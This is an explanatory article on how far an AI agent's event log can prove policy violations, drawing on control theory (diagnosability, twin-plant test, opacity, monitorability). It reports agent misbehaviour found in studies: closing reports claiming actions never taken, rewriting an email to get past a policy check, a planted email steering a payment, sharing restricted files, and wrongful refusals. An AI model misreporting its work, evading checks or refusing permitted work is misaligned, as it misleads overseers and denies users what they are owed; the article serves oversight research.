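# Detecting policy violations by AI agents from event logs: observability and diagnosability

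## What an agent's event log records and what counts as a violation

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that gives it a task, carries out the operations specified in its output, and returns the results so that it can continue. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, move money and manage files, and they set policies for them, for example that no agent may delete a record before a person has approved the deletion. The program usually keeps an event log, which is an ordered record of messages, operations and permissions. Detecting policy violations from event logs means reading the log and concluding that the agent complied, that it broke the policy, or that the question is undetermined because the log is consistent with both.

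### The agent loop and its events

An agent's harness is the program that runs its model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. A tool is any function the harness makes available, such as a command shell, a web search or a payment interface. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The harness is the obvious place to keep the log because it executes every tool call, while the model only writes text naming the tool and its arguments.

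A permission check may come between the request and the execution. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which covers the same cycle for the coding agent Claude Code, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, or have the harness ask each time. The same page shows that tool results return to the model in "UserMessage" entries, the type also used for what a person types, so the label alone doesn't prove that a person wrote the entry.

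Anthropic's monitoring reference lists the events that Claude Code can export: the user's prompt, the model's reply, the decision on a tool call, the tool's result, and a refusal by the model. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page has a similar list for Codex, where exporting is off by default. The table below follows an invented Claude Code session that ends in a deletion. The middle column shows the export with the content settings on, and the right-hand column shows it with those settings at their defaults.

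| Step in the run | With content | By default |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to free some disk space | Text of the message | Length of the message |
| Model proposes a deletion and requests the shell command `rm -r backups/2025` | Text of the proposal | Length of the proposal |
| User answers "Yes" at the permission prompt | Shell tool, accepted, by the user | Shell tool, accepted, by the user |
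| Harness runs the command | Arguments: `rm -r backups/2025` | Size of the arguments in bytes |
| Command finishes | Success, duration | Success, duration |
| Model reports that the folder is gone | Text of the report | Length of the report |

Suppose the policy is that a person must accept every shell command. The default export settles that for this call, since a shared identifier ties the decision to the result. Now suppose the policy forbids deleting anything under `backups`. Byte counts aside, the right-hand column would look the same if the command had merely listed the folder. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call an action like this one covered but not recoverable: the log has an entry for it and lacks the fields needed to reconstruct it. They also prove a simple proposition about such gaps. If a policy requires some field, and that field is missing from every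 step that could bear on the policy, the verdict is undetermined however many events the log holds. (Their own word is "undecidable".)

An event log can also leave it unclear whether a person approved an action. If the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code's interactive version attributes later matching calls to "config", a value it also uses for company settings, an automatic classifier and tools classed as inherently safe. Whether a person approved a later deletion therefore depends on whether a standing permission counts as approval, and even if it does, "config" does not identify which of these sources matched.

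The same action can also appear in several forms. An agent can read a file through the shell, through a file-reading tool, or as part of a larger request. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents while they run, therefore first converts every call into a typed event, so that a policy about reading files can apply to all three.

### The run, the log and the world

The run, the log and the state of the world are easy to confuse. The run is everything that happened while the agent worked. The log is the part of the run that was recorded. The state of the world is the files, balances, contracts and job titles that the run touched or depended on.

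The agent's messages are part of the run, but they are weak evidence about the rest of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Sessions with any tool calls averaged about 65 of them, too many to list in a useful summary, so these omissions are not in themselves a sign of dishonesty. Still, someone who reads only the report learns very little of what happened in the run. Messages can also describe actions that never took place. In one test in *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), an agent used phrases such as "I've logged" on 8 of 50 turns with no matching tool call in the record. Some of the flagged phrases were promises ("I'll verify"), so the count includes both false reports and intentions the agent did not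 carry out.

A missing entry is harder to interpret than a false message. In the same evaluation, a financial-advice agent failed to call a logging tool, which it had to do after any substantive discussion with a client. The absence of that call from the event log proves a violation only if the log is complete. *VIGIL* can treat a missing event as proof that it did not happen because it checks each policy against a complete set of facts about the run. Most readers of logs have no guarantee that the record is complete. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it without incident or rewrote it to get around the check. They regard distinguishing events that did not occur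 from events that were not recorded as an open measurement problem, and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

*AgentTriage* (2026), a method for diagnosing security failures in agent runs, never substitutes expected behaviour for an observation missing from the log. It gives each action one of five statuses (attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown). A request with no result after it should not be marked "executed" just because execution normally follows.

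Policies can govern how an agent acts during a run or the state of the world, and evidence about one may not help with the other. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs that had a perfect score on τ², a benchmark that grades agents on the final contents of a database and on their final message to the user. In many of these runs, the agent still broke procedural rules. Usually it had written to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. In eleven instances, it had done arithmetic in prose when it was required to use a calculator tool. The log records these minor violations, but the final database does not.

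*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies the reverse situation. A user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent lists three files with harmless names and shares them all. One is a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had put there temporarily, and only that department and management may see it. Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases on this pattern, in which no label or file name revealed the restriction, and five models committed the violation in 54 to 59 of them. The experiment tested agents, but a person reading the log afterwards has the same problem. A complete transcript would contain every call and every result, but not who may read the file. The reader has to get that from the permission system, and needs the permissions as they stood when the agent shared the file, because they may have changed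 afterwards.

### Four classes of policy

How much a log must contain depends on the policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) divides policies into four classes.

An *action-local* policy can be checked from the current call alone. For example, a log entry with the tool's name and the amount is enough to check "no transfer above 1,000 euros".

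Whether an action violates a *relational* policy depends on data from earlier in the run. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls in the same order: read the inbox, get past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. A log of tool names is identical for both runs, so telling them apart requires the argument of the last call and the results of the earlier ones. Wu and Gong's *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines how violations of this kind can consist entirely of steps that are innocent on their own. In one of its cases, an agent reads a document meant for a partner firm, then reads a confidential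 quarterly report, then sends the partner a combined summary. Both reads are acceptable, and sending the summary is a violation only because the agent drew on the confidential report it had read earlier.

*Metric* (timed) policies limit how old an earlier event may be. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of consent. Their monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours, but passed it if the user had renewed consent ten hours before the export. They had to write these logs themselves because none of the three benchmark collections they studied contains real timestamps. This is more an oversight in the benchmarks than a technical obstacle, since Claude Code timestamps every event.

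*Content-semantic* policies, such as "Do not give unsafe medical advice", depend on what free text means. Even when the log contains the offending message word for word, a rule about the order and arguments of tool calls will miss it, so a person or a model has to read the text. R-Judge, a collection of agent records labeled safe or unsafe, has many such cases. On this collection, the general-purpose rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones.

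A policy can move out of its class when the log omits events the policy depends on. "Approval before deletion" is relational, but if the log never contains approvals, a checker can only flag every deletion. Better recording would not always help. An approval answers a proposal, so the user needs a turn after the agent proposes something. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, each of the 6,899 runs has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user had no opportunity to give an approval that could be logged.

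### Refusals by people and refusals by agents

In this field, "refusal" can mean either that a person refuses to approve an action the agent has proposed or that the agent refuses a user's request.

When a user refuses a tool call, Claude Code writes a decision event with the value "reject", and a separate field shows whether the user chose "No" or closed the prompt without answering. No result event follows, because the tool never ran. The model still receives a rejection message in place of the result, so the conversation transcript has an entry that the exported event log lacks. Anyone counting results will therefore get different totals from these two records of the same run.

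The agent's own refusals are harder to find. Claude Code logs a refusal event only when the model's response ends with a stop code for refusal. If the agent instead declines in ordinary sentences and ends its turn normally, Claude Code logs the same event as for any other reply, and by default the export includes only the reply's length.

Some policies require the agent to act. Suppose a support agent must grant valid refund claims under 50 euros, but refuses one for 30 euros. A log of its actions contains no refund call, but the same would be true if the agent had rightly declined a request for 500 euros, or if the customer had only wanted the opening hours. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long interactions between users and agents, likewise notes that a correct refusal and an over-refusal may use the same language and differ only in whether the policy permitted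 the action. Sorting the benchmark's runs required the policy, the state of authorization and the environment, along with language models as judges and, where the judges were unsure, human reviewers. Across 13 models, the over-refusal rate ranged from 7% to 33%. These preliminary figures come from scenarios built to test this boundary, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use, but wrongful refusals are clearly common enough to matter. Many policies contain only prohibitions, which an agent cannot break by declining to act. Where a policy includes duties, a log of tool calls alone is not enough to detect wrongful refusals.

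### Two meanings of observability

Software engineers and control theorists use the word "observability" differently. In software, it means the practice and tools of collecting data from running programs. Anthropic's agent software exports metrics (counters for cost, sessions and the like), log events, and traces, which break an interaction into timed segments. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026), engineers use such tools retrospectively, for debugging and later analysis, and the tools do not change what the agent does while it runs.

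In control theory, a system is either observable or not, depending on whether an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960 for linear systems. If a gauge displays only the combined volume of two sealed water tanks, nobody can learn from it how much water is in the left tank, however accurate or frequent the readings are. Similarly, an agent can have excellent observability in the software sense (dashboards, traces, millions of events) but none in the control-theory sense for the question of whether anyone approved a deletion.

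Nobody checking a policy needs to reconstruct the whole run, though. The verdict is enough. What decides whether it is available is the observability specification, the statement of which events and which of their fields go into the log, and who writes them. The specification fixes a log map $L$, which assigns to each possible run the log it would leave. The central question is then whether every violation can be told from every compliant run. The answer is no as soon as there is one run $v$ that breaks the policy and one run $c$ that complies, with

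$$L(v) = L(c).$$

Two runs are indistinguishable if they produce the same log. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without approval in run $v$, while in run $c$ a manager approved the same deletion by telephone and the harness could not record the call. Even a cleverer reader would have the same input in both cases, so any verdict other than "undetermined" will be wrong for one of them.

Recording the telephone approval would distinguish the two runs. A harness that cannot execute a deletion without an approval entry in the log would also remove the ambiguity, because then neither $v$ nor $c$ could happen as described. Whether a reader can detect a violation therefore depends on what the log contains, which runs are possible, and how long the reader can wait, since later events sometimes expose an earlier violation. The formal theory of diagnosability covers both the possible runs and the waiting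 time.

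## When a log is enough: diagnosability and monitorability

Diagnosability was first studied in machines with faults that no sensor registers. Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition in 1995 for discrete event systems, which change through separate events such as a valve closing or a message arriving. An AI agent's run fits this description, with a policy violation in place of the fault. Given a model of all possible runs and a log map, an engineer can work out whether someone reading the log will always eventually learn of a violation. Nobody has a reliable model of this kind for an AI agent, but a toy model is enough to show what a log must contain.

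### Possible runs and the logs they leave

Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, describes a system as a finite automaton. This is a set of states together with the events that can happen in each state and the states they lead to. A possible run is any path through the automaton from a starting state. Some events are observable and the rest are unobservable. The log map is a projection, which deletes the unobservable events and keeps the others in order. For a run $s$ followed by one more event $\sigma$,

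$$L(s\sigma)=\begin{cases}L(s)\,\sigma & \text{if the log records } \sigma,\\ L(s) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

An unrecorded event therefore leaves no gap in the log.

Suppose an agent manages one folder, and the policy forbids deleting it without prior approval. The model below has four states, and "work" stands for any other recorded step.

| State | Situation | Possible next events |
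|---|---|---|
| 0 | Folder exists, no approval | approve (to 1), delete (to 3) |
| 1 | Folder exists, approved | delete (to 2) |
| 2 | Deleted with approval | work (stay in 2) |
| 3 | Deleted without approval | work (stay in 3) |

State 3 is the violation. No event leads out of it, because nothing that happens later can change the fact that the deletion was unapproved.

Log 1 records deletions and work but not approvals, so it shows "delete" followed by "work" for the rest of the run, whether or not anyone approved the deletion. Log 2 also records approvals, so it starts with "approve, delete" in the compliant run and with "delete" in the violating one.

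A reader can track the uncertainty a log leaves by listing the states the agent could be in, a list Yin calls the state estimate. If all of these are violation states, the agent has certainly broken the policy. If none are, the agent has certainly complied so far. If only some are, the verdict is undetermined. With Log 1, the estimate starts as {0, 1}, since an approval may already have come without leaving an entry. It becomes {2, 3} at the entry "delete" and never changes again. With Log 2, the estimate always contains exactly one state. Updating the estimate after each new entry takes little computation, even for large models. Listing every possible estimate can take much more, because a model with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ of them.

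A violation is diagnosable if the estimate always settles on it after a limited number of further events. Zhang (2021), in *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems*, gives the 1995 definition in symbols. Put in terms of violations, it requires a number $k$ such that, for every possible run $s$ that ends in a violation and every continuation $t$ of at least $k$ events,

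$$L(u)=L(st)\;\Longrightarrow\; u \text{ contains a violation},\qquad\text{for every possible run } u.$$

The runs $u$ that satisfy the left-hand side are those that the log cannot distinguish from what actually happened. If even one of them is compliant, the log cannot establish a violation. Log 1 fails for every $k$, because an approved deletion followed by the same amount of work always leaves the same log as an unapproved one. Log 2 passes with $k=0$, because a "delete" entry with no "approve" before it immediately proves a violation.

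Log 2 is enough for one folder but not for two. Suppose the agent looks after folders $x$ and $y$, and the log records the kind of event but not the folder. "Approve $x$, delete $x$" complies with the policy and "approve $x$, delete $y$" breaks it, but the log shows "approve, delete" for both. The log still exposes some violations, such as a deletion before any approval, so a few test runs could easily suggest that it works. It fails the test for diagnosability because it doesn't reveal every violation.

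Log 3 fixes this by naming the folder in each entry, so "delete $y$" without an earlier "approve $y$" again proves a violation. Approvals and deletions both need the name, because "approve, delete $y$" is consistent with an approval for either folder. If each approval covers a single tool call, a shared identifier like the one in Claude Code's export can link the two entries without naming the folder.

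### Detection delay

An engineer can sometimes leave approvals out of the log and still detect an unapproved deletion later. Suppose a reconciliation job compares deletions with a separate register of approvals and writes "mismatch" into Log 1 whenever it finds a deletion without an approval. If at most two other events can occur between the deletion and this entry, the violation is diagnosable with a delay of three events. The delay counts all events, recorded or not, so it does not translate directly into hours, and an agent that waits overnight for a reply may have taken only one step by morning.

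The same requirement can be written as a statement about what the observer knows. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, uses the formula

$$G(e \rightarrow F\,K\,P\,e).$$

Here $e$ means that a violation occurs at this point in the run. $G$ means "at every point", $F$ "now or at some later point", $P$ "now or at some earlier point", and $K$ "the observer knows that". The formula therefore reads: whenever a violation occurs, the observer will at some point know that one has occurred. The $P$ is there because the violation may be long past by the time the observer finds out. "Know" has a precise meaning here, namely that the statement is true in every possible run that leaves the same log up to this point. To require detection within a fixed number $D$ of events, Bollig replaces $F$ with $X^D$, which means "$D$ events later":

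$$G(e \rightarrow X^D K\,P\,e).$$

The two formulas are not equivalent. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault-free system writes the symbol $p$ forever. A faulty one also writes $p$, suffers an error that the log does not show, continues writing $p$ for any finite number of steps, and then switches to $r$ forever. Every faulty run eventually reaches $r$, and $r$ appears only in faulty runs, so the observer always detects the fault. But for any number $D$, some faulty run takes more than $D$ steps after the error to reach $r$. The reconciliation job behaves like this if other tasks can postpone it any number of times but never forever.

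A plain finite automaton cannot express the extra assumption that the job is never postponed forever. If the automaton can postpone the job and return to the same state, it can also repeat that loop endlessly, and on that run the observer never learns of the violation. Bollig excludes the endless loop with a Büchi condition, under which an infinite run counts as possible only if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Without such a condition, the two formulas no longer differ, because if detection is certain in a finite automaton, it is also certain within some fixed number of steps. Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, gives the bound as $2n^2$ steps for a model with $n$ states. For the four-state model the bound is 32 steps, although Log 2 needs no delay.

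A fixed bound also makes it possible to confirm that an agent committed no violations up to a recent point in its run. Bollig proves that a single observer can detect every violation within $D$ events if and only if it can also tell, for any run without violations that has lasted long enough, that the run was clean up to $D$ events ago. If reconciliation always takes place within three events, the absence of a "mismatch" is evidence about everything except the last few steps. When reconciliation is only guaranteed to happen "at some point", that absence proves nothing, however long it lasts.

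These definitions describe what an observer could conclude in principle. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) connects them to actual alarms. It defines a diagnoser as a function from logs to "alarm" or "no alarm" that never raises a false alarm and always outputs "alarm" once $D$ events have passed since a violation. Such a function exists exactly when the bounded formula is true of the model. If the formula is true, the diagnoser can raise the alarm whenever every possible run with the observed log contains a violation. If it is false, some compliant run still has the same log as a violating run $D$ events after the violation, so any function must either miss the violation or raise a false alarm.

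Bollig's notes use a convention in which every step leaves a mark in the log, even if the mark is blank. Under that convention, Log 1 would read "blank, delete" for the approved deletion and "delete" for the unapproved one, so the violation in the folder example would be diagnosable. The projection used above removes the approval without a trace, a variant that Bollig also describes. A harness that numbers all events but records only some of them would produce something close to the blanks. In the toy model, a missing number before the deletion could only be an approval. A real agent takes many kinds of unrecorded steps, so a gap in the numbering would show that something happened but not what.

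### The twin-plant test

Checking diagnosability directly from the definition would require comparing infinitely many runs. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues built the complete table of state estimates, which can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Zhang dates the first fast method to 2001, when Jiang and colleagues introduced the twin plant ("plant" is the control engineers' word for the system under study). The method searches for two indistinguishable runs, one violating and one compliant.

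The test runs two copies of the model side by side. In Cassez's version, the first copy can do anything the model allows, while the second has no violating steps. The copies must take recorded events together, but either can take an unrecorded event alone. Every path through the combined machine is therefore a pair of runs with the same log. If the first copy can commit a violation and then run forever while the second keeps producing the same log, the violation is not diagnosable.

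For the folder under Log 1, the search starts with both copies in state 0. The table below lists every pair it can reach, with the first copy's state on the left.

| Pair | Possible next steps under Log 1 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | First copy approves: (1, 0). Second copy approves: (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Second copy approves: (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | First copy approves: (1, 1). Both delete: (3, 2) |
| (1, 1) | Both delete: (2, 2) |
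| (2, 2) | Both work: (2, 2) |
| (3, 2) | Both work: (3, 2) |

In the last row, (3, 2), the first copy has deleted the folder without approval and the second has deleted it with approval. Both can keep working forever, so the ambiguity lasts. Tracing the path backward gives the two runs that cause it, "delete, work, work, …" and "approve, delete, work, work, …".

Under Log 2, approving is a joint step. From (0, 0), both copies can approve, then both delete, then both work, which gives (1, 1) and (2, 2). The first copy cannot delete in state 0, because the second would have to delete at the same time, and it has no step for an unapproved deletion. The search ends after three pairs without finding a violation that has a compliant twin.

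With two folders and no names in the log, the two copies can again produce the same log when the first approves $x$ and deletes $y$ while the second approves $x$ and deletes $x$. Log 3 separates them because it records "delete $y$" and "delete $x$" as different entries, so the copies cannot take them as one joint step. With the reconciliation job, the pair (3, 2) can still arise, but it cannot last, because after at most two more steps the first copy has to write "mismatch", a step the second copy does not have.

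For a model with $n$ states, Cassez's search has at most $4n^2$ states to look through. Each copy can be in any of $n$ states, which gives $n^2$ pairs. The search also tracks whether the first copy has committed a violation yet and whether it took part in the latest step, and each of these doubles the number of states. It needs to track the latter because the second copy might go around an unrecorded loop while the first stands still, which would not show whether the violating run can continue undetected. The test takes time proportional to the square of the model's size. Repeating a similar test for different values of $D$ finds the shortest delay that the log can guarantee, but takes time proportional to the fourth power of the model's size.

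Searching pairs of states can still take too long when the model is huge. Each folder can be in four situations, so two folders give 16 states, and ten give over a million states and over a trillion pairs. Here an engineer only needs to check a model of one folder, because the policy treats each folder separately and Log 3 records their names. This shortcut doesn't work for policies that link several objects. *Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (Brandán-Briones, Madalinski and Ponce-de-León, 2015) uses a more compact notation for components that run in parallel, which often saves memory.

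Early versions of the test assumed that a system never stops and never runs forever without producing a recorded event, but agents can do both. According to Zhang, Cassez and Tripakis removed these assumptions in 2008. To handle runs that end, Cassez adds an unrecorded loop to each final state, so that a finished run counts as one that continues with no more recorded events. This can change the result. If the reconciliation job works only while the agent is running, and the agent can stop immediately after an unapproved deletion, the ambiguous pair lasts forever and the test fails, so the job has to keep running after the agent stops.

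When the test fails, standard verification tools also return the pair of runs that made it fail. This pair is more useful to a log designer than the result alone, because it shows which difference the log leaves out. Brandán-Briones and colleagues note that an undiagnosable system usually needs more sensors. For an agent, the equivalent of a sensor is a recorded event or field.

Timestamps can sometimes supply the missing information. Cassez discusses a system in which the time between two recorded events is at most three units in normal operation and longer only after a fault, so the interval alone reveals the fault. If getting approval always takes at least three seconds, a log that timestamps the agent's proposal and the deletion shows that any deletion within one second of the proposal was unapproved. If the deletion came after ten seconds, the timestamps don't show whether it was approved.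 Checking diagnosability takes much more computation for timed models than for untimed ones. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known methods can take exponential time.

### Opacity, the opposite aim

Sometimes the people who design a log want its readers not to find something out. A company may want an audit log to reveal unapproved deletions without revealing whether anyone opened a particular employee's medical file. A secret $s$ is opaque if the observer never knows that it has occurred:

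$$G\,\neg K\,P\,s.$$

In other words, every run that contains the secret has a twin without it that leaves the same log.

If the "secret" is the unapproved deletion, Log 1 is opaque because every log it produces fits a compliant run. Opacity is a stronger condition than a lack of diagnosability. With two folders and no names, Log 2 reveals a deletion that comes before any approval, but not the deletion of $y$ after an approval for $x$. A log like this, which reveals only some violations, is neither diagnosable nor opaque, and neither property measures the share it reveals.

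Opacity is much harder to check than diagnosability. A single violating run with a compliant twin shows that a violation is not diagnosable, so the search can go through pairs of runs. Showing that a secret leaks requires a log for which *every* matching run contains the secret. No pair can establish this, so the general method has to follow the whole state estimate. For a system with 20 states, Cassez's test for diagnosability has at most 1,600 combinations to search, while there are more than a million possible state estimates.

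Bollig's proof that opacity is inherently hard to decide goes roughly as follows. It constructs a system with a private branch and a public branch. The private branch starts with the secret and can then write any string of symbols. The public branch can write only the strings that a given automaton accepts. The secret is opaque exactly if the automaton accepts every string, because only then can the public branch write everything the private one can. Deciding whether an arbitrary automaton accepts every string is a well-known PSPACE-complete problem, so deciding opacity is at least as hard.

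### Monitorability

Diagnosability depends on a model of the possible runs, whereas classical runtime monitoring treats every sequence of events as possible and assumes that the log records every event so far. The log still covers only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely, so Bollig's monitors have three verdicts. "True" means that the run satisfies the policy however it continues, "false" means that it violates the policy however it continues, and "?" means that both are still possible.

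In Bollig's notation, the rule "never delete before approval" has the form $G(q \rightarrow P\,p)$, which means that at every point where there is a deletion ($q$), there has been an approval ($p$). A finite log can be enough to show that this rule was broken, because if it contains a deletion with no approval before it, no later event can undo the violation. Rules of this kind, where every violation shows after finitely many events, are called safety properties.

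A single report is enough to confirm the rule "the agent eventually reports to the user" ($F\,p$), but no finite log can refute it, because a report could still come later. Rules like this are called co-safety properties, meaning that whenever the rule is satisfied, finitely many events are enough to confirm it.

The table compares four rules, assuming a complete log and no knowledge of the agent.

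| Policy | Formula | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens the payroll folder | $G\,\neg q$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| No deletion before approval | $G(q \rightarrow P\,p)$ | Yes | Yes, once there is an approval | Yes |
| The agent eventually reports | $F\,p$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent keeps reporting, without end | $G\,F\,p$ | No | No | No |

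The second row applies only if one approval covers the folder permanently. If every deletion needs its own approval, a finite log can still show that the agent broke the rule, but it can no longer establish that the agent won't break it later.

A policy is monitorable if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. The policy in the last row is not monitorable because, after any finite number of reports, the reports could continue forever or stop for good, so a monitor would always show "?".

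Policy writers can usually avoid the problem with "eventually" by setting a deadline. If the policy is "The agent reports within 20 events", a log with no report by event 20 shows a violation. The duty to pay a valid refund claim also needs a deadline, because otherwise a support agent that hasn't paid could still pay later. An entry that marks the end of the run works too, since it turns "eventually" into "before the end". The entry has to be reliable, because if the harness crashes before writing it, a missing report or payment can't be counted as a violation.

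When the log is incomplete, monitorability depends on what the log leaves out, and the model of possible runs matters again. With Log 1, even the approval rule is unmonitorable for the single folder, because once "delete" has appeared, no continuation can produce a verdict. Such a beginning is known as an "ugly" prefix (Bollig).

Monitorability is also a weaker guarantee than diagnosability. Suppose the reconciliation job may run at any time but may also never run. The rule is monitorable because a "mismatch" can still follow any log that does not yet contain a verdict. But the violation is not diagnosable, because the job may never run. If the deletion was in fact approved, no verdict will ever arrive, though the observer cannot rule one out. Bollig and colleagues point out that monitorability depends on which continuations remain possible after each observation, whereas diagnosability depends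 on what happens along each run.

For rules of the form "this never happens", diagnosability does imply monitorability. Suppose violations are diagnosable. If no run that fits a given log ever contains a violation, the verdict is already "true". Otherwise, at least one such run contains a violation, and following that run far enough produces a log that proves it. Every log therefore either has a definite verdict or can be extended to one that does.

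### Several observers with partial logs

So far we have assumed one observer with one log. In many companies, the harness records an agent's deletions, a separate service records approvals, and different people read the two logs.

In the simplest arrangement, each observer works alone and raises the alarm if it is certain that a violation has occurred. Violations are codiagnosable if at least one observer always becomes certain within a fixed delay. Violations in the folder example are not codiagnosable. The harness's record is Log 1, and the approval service's record is empty whether the agent has made an unapproved deletion or has not deleted anything yet. Neither observer can be certain, although the two records together contain everything in Log 2.

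With several observers, being able to detect violations also no longer guarantees being able to certify their absence. In a variation on one of Bollig's examples, every unapproved deletion leads to a complaint, which goes to one of two support desks. The desk that receives the complaint knows of the violation, so violations are codiagnosable. But when there has been no violation, neither desk can certify this alone, because it can't rule out that a complaint went to the other desk.

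Combining the records solves this problem if the result shows the order of the entries. Suppose the policy requires approval before a deletion, but a manager can also approve one afterward. In both the compliant run "approve, delete" and the violating run "delete, approve", the harness records one deletion and the approval service records one approval. An auditor with both records therefore cannot tell the runs apart. Timestamps from a common clock or sequence numbers from a shared counter would distinguish them.

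The lack of a common order also makes the design question much harder. The twin-plant test always gives an answer for a single log, but no algorithm can determine, for every finite model, whether two separate records are enough to classify every run. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, cites this as an earlier result and proves that the problem remains undecidable when each of the two observers sends a central office only one bit, based on its own record. The office combines the bits by exclusive or (XOR), so it classifies the run as belonging to the specified set if exactly one bit is 1. No algorithm can decide, for every model, whether the observers have rules for choosing their bits that make the office right every time. Yin also extends the result to fault diagnosis.

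The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one string of letters can be turned into another using a list of permitted replacements, such as "ab" for "ba" and the reverse. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm solves this problem in all cases. Yin translates any instance of it into a model with two observers, so that a method for the observers would also solve the string problem.

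Whether the question is decidable depends on how the office combines the bits. If it raises an alarm when at least one observer reports a violation, or only when both do, the question can be decided in time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of observers. Under these rules, changing a bit from 0 to 1 can change the result in only one direction, whereas under XOR the direction depends on the other observer's bit. Few companies would choose XOR for an alarm, but the undecidability result matters because it rules out a general method for finding out whether some arrangement of local rules and a central decision would work.

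Some cases are still easy to analyse, such as the example of approval after the fact, which took a few lines. But because the general problem is undecidable, engineers who keep separate records cannot count on a test that works for every system. If they merge the records into a single ordered log, they can use the twin-plant test again.

When a full merger is impractical, recording what passes between the components can help. Brandán-Briones and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Ye and Dague that diagnosability from local observations is undecidable if communication between the components goes unobserved, so their own method requires components to interact through recorded events. It is meant for systems whose parts come from different suppliers, where the whole may be undiagnosable even if every part is diagnosable by itself. Each supplier gives the others only a fault-free model of its component,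 which specifies how the component should behave. Each supplier then checks its own component in combination with the fault-free models of the rest, and if all these checks succeed, the complete system is diagnosable. Applying this method to agents from several companies working on one task would require recording every message and hand-over between them.

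## What no reader of an agent's log can decide

The twin-plant test needs a finite model of everything the agent can do, and nobody has such a model for an agent that runs on a language model. Showing that a log is not enough is much easier. It takes only two possible runs, one compliant and one not, that leave the same log. Several papers from 2026 use such pairs to prove that some important questions about agents can't be answered from common kinds of records.

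### The condition for a detector without errors

Let $R$ be the set of possible runs, $V$ the set of those that break the policy, and $L$ the map from each run to its log. A detector is a rule that assigns "violation" or "compliant" to every log. Some detector classifies every run in $R$ correctly if and only if no run in $V$ leaves the same log as a compliant run.

The first half of the proof uses the same reasoning as the telephone approval. If such a pair exists, any detector is wrong about one of the two runs. If no such pair exists, all the possible runs behind a given log have the same status, so the detector can return that status. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the first half for any kind of observation and any yes-or-no property, and also covers detectors that decide partly at random. To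 avoid all errors, such a detector would have to raise an alarm with probability 1 on the violating run and 0 on the compliant one, which is impossible when the logs are identical.

In symbols, the condition is

$$V = L^{-1}(L(V)) \cap R.$$

Here $L(V)$ is the set of logs that violating runs leave, and $L^{-1}(L(V))$ contains every conceivable run that leaves one of those logs. After removing the impossible runs, only violations should remain, a condition control theorists call pre-normality. Pre-normality is symmetric, so if a reader can recognize every violating run from its log, they can also recognize every compliant run. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows that diagnosability is equivalent to a delayed version of pre-normality, which has to hold only for violating runs with at least $N$ log entries, for some number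 $N$. The equivalence assumes that only finitely many different logs can come before the first violation.

If the condition is met, a correct detector exists, but no one may know how to build it, as is the case for the ban on unsafe medical advice.

### When nothing limits what the agent may do

Without a model, an auditor has to treat every sequence of events as possible, and $R$ drops out of the formula. Error-free detection then requires that the recorded events and fields alone determine whether a run complies. A policy writer can test this by changing one unrecorded detail at a time. If any such change can make a violating run compliant, no detector can be free of errors.

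A limit of 1,000 euros per transfer passes this test if the log includes amounts. A rule that a person must approve each deletion fails if the log omits approvals, because adding or removing an approval changes the verdict but not the log. Wu and Gong's example of the onboarding folder also fails, because changing who may read a file doesn't change the agent's transcript.

Waiting doesn't help either, because without a model nothing guarantees that a later entry, such as the reconciliation job's "mismatch", will expose the violation.

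### Ruling out runs instead of adding fields

According to the formula, an engineer can make violations detectable either by recording more, which changes $L$, or by preventing some runs, which shrinks $R$. The usual tool for preventing runs is a gateway, a program that tool calls have to pass through and that can block them.

In the example of the agent with two folders, if the log records approvals and deletions without folder names, "approve, delete" is ambiguous because the agent may have deleted folder $y$ after an approval for folder $x$. If the gateway gives each run access to only one folder, this cannot happen, and the log is sufficient without a new field, as Log 2 was for a single folder.

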